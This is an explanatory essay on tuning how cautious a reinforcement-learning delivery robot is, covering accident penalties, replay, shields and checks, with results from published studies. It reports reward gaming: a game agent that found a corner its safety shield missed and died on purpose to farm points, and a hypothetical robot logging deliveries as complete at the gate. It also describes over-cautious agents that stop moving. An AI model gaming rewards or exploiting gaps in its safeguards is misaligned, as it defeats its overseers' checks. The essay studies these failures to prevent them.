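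Discounting can make the gap too small or too large. Suppose the robot makes one decision a second with a discount factor of 0.99, and receives its $10 fee at the customer's door. Ten minutes from the door, the fee is worth about two cents after discounting, so a ten-second wait seems to cost about a fifth of a cent. Ten seconds from the door, the same wait seems to cost 86 cents. If the true cost is three cents, the robot will wait far too readily early in the trip and not nearly readily enough near the end. Tomilin and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 but reported undiscounted totals, and the company should also use undiscounted totals when it measures the burden.

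### What the reward leaves out

Even an accurate estimate of future reward is a poor estimate of the burden if the reward is incomplete. For example, if the robot earns a fixed fee per trip, the reward doesn't reflect the cost of waiting unless it includes a charge for time. That charge should equal what the robot could otherwise earn. Three cents for ten seconds is $10.80 an hour, which may be reasonable at lunchtime. At three in the morning, a robot with no other orders loses only a little battery power by waiting. A fixed charge would therefore underestimate the cost of care at noon and overestimate it at night.

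Learned payoffs also omit the harm a precaution does to other people. A robot that blocks a wheelchair while it waits loses no reward, so the company has to estimate that harm separately and add it to the burden of the precaution.

The agent may also have found a way to collect rewards it hasn't earned. Suppose a fast robot has learned to register a delivery as complete at the garden gate, and the company later refunds 5% of its customers. If the longer stops at level 2 prevent this, the robot's reward falls by 50 cents a trip, but the company loses nothing because it would have refunded that money anyway. The company should calculate the burden from its accounts after refunds, not from the reward the agent received in training.

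Many rewards are measured in points rather than money. They may combine speed, smoothness and distance from the curb, and the training program may rescale the total. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, multiply rewards by 0.1 during training, so a gap of 1 between two learned values represents 10 points in the task. To convert points into dollars, the company has to know what a point is worth and check that it is worth the same everywhere.

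Putting reward and safety on a common scale in place of the conversion still sets a price on accidents, but nobody chooses that price, and it depends on which options are compared. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from industrial planning, uses a common scale to compare training methods, but warns that doing so can shrink large differences in safety and favor methods with high rewards. Suppose the company scales the delivery robot's earnings and accident rates from 0 to 1 across the four levels and weights them equally. It then treats $1.40 a trip as equal to nine accidents in ten million trips, which prices an accident at $1.56 million. If it drops level 0 from the comparison, the price rises to $3 million.

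### Care gets cheaper with practice

The burden of a precaution also depends on whether the agent has had a chance to adapt to it. In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021) studied agents that lose points for observing their surroundings. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps and earns a point for each. With a penalty of 0.3 points per observation, an agent that looks at every step scores at most 140. Agents trained with this penalty learned to look at every other step and still kept the pole up. They scored about 170, because they lost 30 points to observation instead of 60.

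The pattern of observations depended on the task. An agent that landed a simulated spacecraft made an observation at every step at the start, at every other step in the middle and not at all just before landing. These agents saved money by dropping observations the task didn't require. A delivery robot might also drop observations that protect pedestrians, and its payoffs would not reveal the mistake.

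A robot can also take the full precaution and rearrange its work around it, for example by choosing routes with fewer crossings. The company can get an upper limit on the burden by adding longer waits to the old policy without retraining, because the best policy with those waits can't do worse than the old policy with the waits added.

Retraining doesn't always find that better policy. Tomilin and colleagues took agents trained without a safety limit and retrained them with one on the hardest version of several tasks. On a walking task, these agents earned more than agents trained with the limit from the start, which were more cautious than necessary. On the robot-arm task, three of the four methods ended up over the limit.

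Level 3 would be worthwhile for the delivery robot only if retraining cut the cost of the third step from 60 cents to under 20. A smaller reduction could change the decision about the second step. If that step cost 45 cents when the company first added the longer waits but 30 cents after retraining, measuring before retraining would lead the company to stop at level 1 by mistake.

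## Training the agent to the chosen level of care

A company that has settled on level 2 could program the robot with a speed limit and a fixed wait at every curb, but fixed settings waste time on empty paths and may allow too little time outside a school. A robot that learns where to wait could have just as few accidents at a lower cost, if training leads it to the right amount of care overall.

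One way to train the robot is to charge it $2 million for each accident and have it maximize what remains. Level 2 then has the highest average reward, $8.80 a trip, but a robot that learns only from its own trips will usually settle on a different level.

### What the robot learns from its own accidents

Suppose the robot tries each level for 100,000 trips and then keeps the one with the highest average payoff. It has about a 90% chance of having no accident at level 0. In that case level 0 averages $10, which no other level can match, so the robot keeps level 0 because extra care appears not to be worth its cost.

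If the robot does have an accident at level 0, it will probably have just one. Spread over 100,000 trips, the $2 million loss makes the harm look like $20 a trip instead of $2, so level 0 seems to lose $10 a trip. If the robot judges each level only by that level's record, it then moves to level 1, where it has probably had no accident. If it instead takes the accident as evidence about every level and multiplies the expected harm at each level by ten, it moves to level 3 and becomes too careful.

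The robot that judges each level separately has about a 90.5% chance of choosing level 0 and a 9.1% chance of choosing level 1. It chooses level 2 about once in 270 attempts, even though the penalty is exactly right. Ten million trips at each level would give it a much better chance of choosing level 2 but would cause about 17 accidents.

People make a similar mistake. In 2004 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev reported that people who learned about gambles by sampling the outcomes chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warranted, while people who read a description of the odds chose as if rare outcomes mattered more. This was partly because many of the people who sampled drew too few outcomes to see the rare one.

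This suggests charging the robot for expected harm on every trip instead of waiting for it to experience accidents. The company can set the charge from its own estimates, from $2.00 at level 0 to $0.20 at level 3. Rare accidents then disappear from the training data. With the same 100,000 trips at each level, the robot can measure the ten-cent difference between levels 1 and 2 with a standard error of about two cents, and it will almost always choose level 2. The designer can set the level by changing the charge. But the robot can't correct the company's estimates, so if they are four times too high, it will be too careful without any sign of trouble in training.

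### How large to make the penalty

If the designer does penalize accidents, the size of the penalty determines which level is best on average. Level 2 is best when the penalty equals the $2 million loss, level 3 when it is more than three times the loss, and staying in the depot when it is more than 43 times the loss, or $86 million. Raising the penalty doesn't help train a robot that has never had an accident, because the robot has never received the penalty.

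Some researchers look for the smallest penalty that makes an agent as safe as possible. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for tasks that end either safely or in an accident:

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C.

D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish the task. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest amount by which switching between two policies changes the chance of a safe ending. When choices make little difference, C is small and the penalty has to be large.

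Suppose each delivery is a single step, so that D is 1, and the robot can choose among the four levels and the depot. Rewards range from $0 to $10, and the smallest difference in accident rates is one in ten million. The formula then gives a penalty of $100 million, which keeps the robot in the depot. This is the right answer to the question the formula addresses, because only the depot has no accidents. But the formula doesn't include the severity of an accident, so the penalty would be the same if each accident cost $200.

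In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues don't calculate C. Their program bases the penalty on the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has learned so far, and raises the penalty as accidents lower those values. For the delivery robot, the gap would start at about $10, so the penalty would start far too low.

The method worked well in simulations where accidents were common. A robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles crashed much less often with this penalty than with two standard methods with an accident limit of zero. It also earned less reward and took wide detours. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies are very risk-averse and that the method doesn't distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby. They suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm, which would let a designer require less care.

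The minimum penalty that Zhang and Guo use with their risk predictor can also only make the agent more careful. Their program recalculates the minimum after each accident and raises the penalty if the result is higher, but never lowers it. The minimum depends on how many steps the agent took before the accident. With a discount factor of 0.99, a starting risk near zero and the risk threshold they used, an accident after 100 steps requires a penalty of about 18 times the range of rewards per step. An accident after 500 steps requires about 257 times that range, because discounting shrinks penalties that come late. A robot that hit somebody at the end of a long trip would therefore become more careful than one that did the same harm soon after leaving the depot.

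### Accidents the robot forgets

A robot can also forget an accident. Under the learning rule that moves an estimate a tenth of the way toward each new result, one accident lowers the estimate for level 0 from $10 to about −$200,000, and the robot switches to level 1. If it never tries level 0 again, it stays at level 1 until it has an accident there, on average 2.5 million trips later. After further accidents it moves to level 2, then to level 3 and finally to the depot. It goes from too little care to too much, and runs at the right level for about five million trips in between.

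If the robot occasionally tries level 0 again, it makes the opposite mistake. Each trip without an accident removes a tenth of the error, and after 123 such trips level 0 looks better than level 1 again. The robot could update its estimate in smaller steps, but for the estimate to reflect a one-in-a-million event, it would have to average over millions of trips, which would make it just as slow to adjust to any other change.

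Neural networks have a related problem. They learn from a stock of recorded experience, and accidents make up less of that stock as the agent gets better at avoiding them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simple game. The player stands on a slope and earns more the higher it stands, but falls to its death if it goes over the top. It only has to walk up when it is below a certain height and down when it is above it. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, but with more training it drifted into always walking up and kept falling off.

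Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts whether an accident will follow within a set number of steps. It keeps a permanent record of the states that came just before accidents, and half of its training examples come from that record. The agent's learning target then becomes

reward + value of the next state − λF,

where F is the predicted danger of the next state and λ sets how much the prediction counts. In the slope game, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs.

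How far ahead the fear model predicts danger also matters. When agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, those with five steps of warning sometimes had high failure rates, because by then it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used 20 steps. The fear model raised scores on three Atari video games, but in *Seaquest* the agent died about as often as it did without the model.

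The designer can choose λ, but λ doesn't directly set the level of care. Because half of the fear model's examples are dangerous, F is much higher than the real chance of an accident. If a crossing is ten times as common in the record of danger as in ordinary driving, F is about 91% there, even if only one visit in 100,000 ends in an accident. The robot will avoid such crossings or hesitate at them.

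Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in danger zones, this reduces the agent's reward by at most λε per step. The limit is useful if good policies rarely go near danger. In the slope game, λ was 40, so the limit would exceed 1, the largest possible loss, for a policy that spent more than 2.5% of its time in danger zones. A delivery robot might spend more than that, because it has to cross streets on nearly every trip.

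In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a very large penalty is enough. They made part of the screen in the video game *Pong* off limits and set a penalty for entering it that was larger than the highest score the agent could earn. The agent learned to stay out most of the time, but its rate of violations never seemed to reach zero. To find out why, they counted how often an agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the zone when a safeguard blocked it.

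| Attempts per 100 games | Agent chooses partly at random | Agent always takes its preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Learning off | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't reduce the agent's attempts at the forbidden move while it was still learning. The attempts became rarer only when Saunders and colleagues switched learning off, which strongly suggests that the agent was forgetting. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%.

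Those agents were small by today's standards, but the problem comes from the data, so a larger network doesn't automatically solve it. Later researchers have mostly tried to keep accidents in the training data or maintain a permanent list of forbidden actions. The delivery company can also freeze the policy after testing and let it learn again only in a simulator. Freezing preserves the robot's level of care, even if that level is wrong, and the robot can't adapt to a new city until the next update.

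### Showing the robot more accidents

The company can also make accidents more common in training than on the street. Testers do this to measure accident rates, and the same correction works here. For example, one difficult crossing appears on one trip in 10,000 and causes most accidents at level 2. If half of the simulated trips pass it, the robot has an accident there about once in 1,100 trips. Each accident has a weight of 0.0002, so it counts as a $400 loss. The average harm from this crossing is still 36 cents a trip, but it now comes from fairly common $400 losses instead of a $2 million loss once in 5.6 million trips. The robot can learn this average to within about five cents from 58,000 trips instead of 290 million.

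With the right weights, the designer can set the level through the penalty, and a penalty of $2 million leads to level 2. Without them, the robot becomes too careful. Accidents that appear in training a thousand times too often, each counted in full, act as a harm multiplier of 1,000, and the robot learns to stay in the depot. A common method, *prioritized replay*, trains the agent more often on the recorded moments it predicted worst. It corrects for this with weights raised to a power β, which gradually increases to 1 during training. At β = 0.5 the correction is only partial, so accidents that appear a thousand times too often still count about 32 times too much, which leads to level 3. The company should therefore wait until β has reached 1 before judging the robot's level of care.

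Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, an earlier version of their city-driving study, tested prioritized replay on simulated cars. At each moment, the program estimated the probability of a collision and how badly it would hurt each party, so the car learned from risk as well as from actual crashes. The training cost combined the average risk, how unequally the risk was spread and the worst possible harm. It was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. Li and Okhrin trained the cars on 1,300 scenes recorded in real traffic and tested them on 75 others. They set three limits on the training cost and measured the risk to other people:

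| Limit on training cost | Risk to others with prioritized replay | Risk to others without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (loosest) | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| 0.6 (strictest) | 0.071 | 0.165 |

A car trained without any such cost had a risk of 0.398. A stricter limit made the car safer with prioritized replay, but without it the stricter limits came with slightly higher risk, so the designer couldn't use the limit to control the level of care. The evidence is limited because the variation between scenes was about as large as the averages. For cars trained to protect only their own passengers, the risk to others didn't fall steadily even with prioritized replay. The best car cautiously stayed behind a cyclist on a busy two-way road, while the others tried to overtake. Staying behind the cyclist on an empty road would suggest too much care.

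Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying accidents more often, but it didn't improve on their standard agent. One possible reason is that they replayed only the accidents themselves, whereas Li and Okhrin's car could also learn from risky moments that didn't end in an accident. Lipton and colleagues concluded that their agent needed to learn about the danger zone around an accident. For a delivery robot, this is a reason to replay near misses too, with their estimated risk attached.

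### Training on the worst outcomes

Some designers train agents on a risk-sensitive objective, such as the tail average, instead of the ordinary average. This doesn't make up for missing experience. After 100,000 trips at level 0 without an accident, the worst 5% of trips have the same payoff as the rest, so the robot still chooses level 0. After a single accident, the tail average falls to −$390 a trip, and the robot overreacts more than it would with the ordinary average.

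If the robot knew the true rates, the designer could set the level of care by choosing the share of trips in the tail. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, found that changing this share had little effect in practice. Their agents had to cross a grid on which some squares occasionally contained lava. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. One agent was trained on a tail of 25% and another on a tail of 75%. The delivery robot would choose level 3 with the first tail and level 2 with the second, but both agents on the grid learned to hardly move.

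An ordinary agent with no special caution also stopped moving in most runs. Stopping made some sense, because if one attempt in a hundred ended in lava, the average loss would cancel the 10 points for reaching the goal. But about 94% of the layouts had no lava, and the agent received a signal identifying the layout, at least for the more common ones, so it could have learned to move safely in most of them. It stopped moving before it had learned which layouts were dangerous.

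Averaging over bad outcomes can also lower performance without improving safety. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a set of networks to predict what would happen in several versions of a task, then moved the agent to an unfamiliar version. One type of agent planned for the average of the worst half of the predicted outcomes. Another planned for the average of all of them, minus a penalty for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, the first type scored about 750 points, the second about 1,400, and an agent with no extra caution nearly 1,200. The agent with the catastrophe penalty also had the fewest catastrophes.

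A designer might instead want the robot to weigh risks as people do. Prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles, includes a formula for this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss with probability p receives a weight of

p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

A chance of one in a million then counts as about 72 in a million, and a chance of one in ten million as about 148 in ten million. Even at level 3, the accident would count as a loss of about $30 a trip, so the robot would stay in the depot. But Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to choices in which people were told the odds and the probabilities were much larger. People who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, so copying their behavior instead could lead the robot to choose level 0.

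### Blocking dangerous actions

All these methods change the robot's objective. The designer can also leave its reward alone and restrict its actions. A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action before the robot takes it, and rejects or replaces dangerous ones. One form of shield, *action masking*, removes dangerous actions from the robot's options before it chooses.

The learning program must account for the shield. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent should learn from the action it carried out, not only from the one it proposed. Suppose the robot proposes to go and the shield makes it wait. If the robot credits the safe result to "go", it will learn that going is harmless, which becomes dangerous if anybody switches the shield off. Masking requires a similar adjustment. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the program estimates the value of the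 next situation only from the actions the mask allows there. Otherwise the robot might head for a crossing because of a shortcut that the mask blocks.

Shperberg and colleagues built the simplest kind of shield, a table of actions that have led to catastrophe. After each mistake, the program added the situation and the action to the table and never allowed that combination again. On the lava grid, only this agent learned the best policy quickly. It could move freely in the common layouts because the table kept it from repeating its mistakes there. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, which is encouraging for a company with a large fleet.

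The table works because the grid has a limited number of situations and the agent learns immediately which action was the mistake. On a street, the fatal decision may come long before the collision, and Shperberg and colleagues note that chance makes that decision even harder to identify. Suppose a robot hits somebody at an ordinary crossing where the risk is one in a million. The table would permanently ban crossing there at full speed, although the crossing is no more dangerous than any other. New entries can only make the robot more careful, so the designer can raise the level of care but not lower it. Excess caution shows up as routes that get longer each year.

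A shield can also rely on estimated risk. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses a program called a *safety critic*, which estimates the chance that an action will eventually lead to failure and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold the designer chooses. The critic can be attached to a separately trained policy. For the delivery robot, the threshold works like a cap on the probability of an accident, and a threshold of three in ten million trips would require level 2. The designer can therefore set the level of care and lower it later. But the critic has to distinguish a risk of two in ten million from a risk of four in ten million, which is as hard as measuring the accident rates. If it overestimates the risk, it may block every action except waiting at the curb.

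*Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* (Fan et al., 2025) combines masking with prioritized replay, which trains the mask more often on the records that matter for safety. Fan et al. report nearly the highest possible safety on driving and control tasks, and the best trade-off between reward and safety. The method suits a designer who wants as much safety as the task allows. For the delivery robot, that would be level 3 rather than level 2.

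A person can supply examples of dangerous actions so that training doesn't have to wait for catastrophes. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every forbidden move. A network trained to imitate these decisions then took over. It prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* while the agent learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, where the dangers were more varied, it cut deaths by a factor of 50.

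An earlier version of the *Road Runner* network didn't recognize the danger in one corner of the screen. The agent could collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. After 16 million frames, it found that corner and waited there to be killed. Correcting mistakes in the training examples took 20 minutes and reduced deaths by a factor of 20. A delivery robot rewarded for speed might likewise discover the situations in which its shield fails.

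The designer can adjust such a network by changing the threshold at which it blocks an action. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold that blocks far too many actions and relaxing it until the agent can learn its task. Few other procedures approach the right level of care by starting with too much.

It requires many examples of danger, however. The time a person must spend watching is

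time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In *Pong*, collecting examples of 120 catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, there were about 100,000 observations per catastrophe, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. A delivery company would need about 120 million trips to collect 120 real accidents at level 0, so it would have to use simulated accidents, or near misses in which its remote operators prevented an accident.

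### Caution about the unfamiliar

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, the agent's caution comes from its uncertainty about its reward, and nobody has to tell it which situations are dangerous. The method first trains several neural networks to predict rewards from the same experience. Their predictions differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. The program then repeatedly draws N reward functions from this group, picks the k under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those k.

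In the earlier task, the agent either names a handwritten digit or asks for help, which always earns 0.25. When it sees an unfamiliar symbol, ten networks might predict rewards for its best guess that average 0.4. An agent that plans for the average will guess, but if the three lowest predictions average only 0.05, an agent that plans for the worst three will ask for help. All ten networks predict 0.25 for asking for help, because that reward never varies. *Learning to Be Cautious* identifies this agreement as the reason the agent prefers to ask for help when in doubt.

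The designer sets the degree of caution through k. When k equals N, the agent goes by the average, and a smaller k makes it more careful. But k controls how the agent responds to disagreement between networks, not how likely an accident is. After 100,000 trips at level 0 without an accident, all ten networks would predict about $10 a trip, and the robot would stay at level 0 whatever the value of k. On its first day of snow, the networks might disagree widely, and the robot would then slow down or call an operator. The method can therefore supplement level 2 in conditions the company didn't test, but it can't produce level 2 by itself. If the robot keeps calling operators in ordinary conditions, k is too small or the networks have had too little training data.

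This kind of caution can fade as the robot learns. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with a catastrophe penalty. Given a wider car than they had practiced with, these agents drove more slowly and took wider turns, while agents without the penalty clipped the corner. As the cautious agents gathered experience, their predictions became more precise. On familiar versions of the driving and pole-balancing tasks, they did slightly worse than the agents without the penalty.

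Agents built on language models may not need to have accidents to learn about them, because a designer can describe accidents in words. The 2026 study of character training made such models more risk-averse in this way, but it trained a general attitude to gambles rather than a specific number of accidents per million tasks. A designer can give an agent written instructions to be more careful, but the company would still have to measure how much more careful the agent becomes.

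### Checking the trained robot

The company can detect too much care much more easily than too little, because care reduces earnings on every trip. Before any charge for risk or accidents, a robot should earn $9.20 a trip at level 2 and $8.60 at level 3. Over 20,000 trips, the company can measure the average with a standard error of about 3.5 cents, which is precise enough to tell the two levels apart. This check works only if the robot is otherwise efficient, since a robot might also earn $8.60 because it hasn't finished learning.

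The accident rate alone is a poor measure of success. On the lava grid, the agents that hardly moved made the fewest mistakes. The company should count accidents per completed delivery and also record how many orders the robot refuses, how long it stands still and how often it calls an operator.

The robot can also spend the right total on care but in the wrong places. If it waits as long on an empty path as outside a school, it may earn $9.20 and still have more accidents than it should at level 2. The company can test for this in the simulator by removing one wait at a time and comparing the increase in expected harm with what the wait cost. A wait that clearly costs more than the harm it prevents is excess care, and the company can move that time to more dangerous crossings.

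If the robot is too careful everywhere, the company can lower the penalty, loosen the shield's threshold or correct the weights on replayed accidents, and then retrain it. If the method only lets the penalty rise or a table grow, the company will have to override it. After retraining, the company should repeat both the simulated accidents and the earnings check, because the robot may no longer avoid some of the dangers it avoided before.
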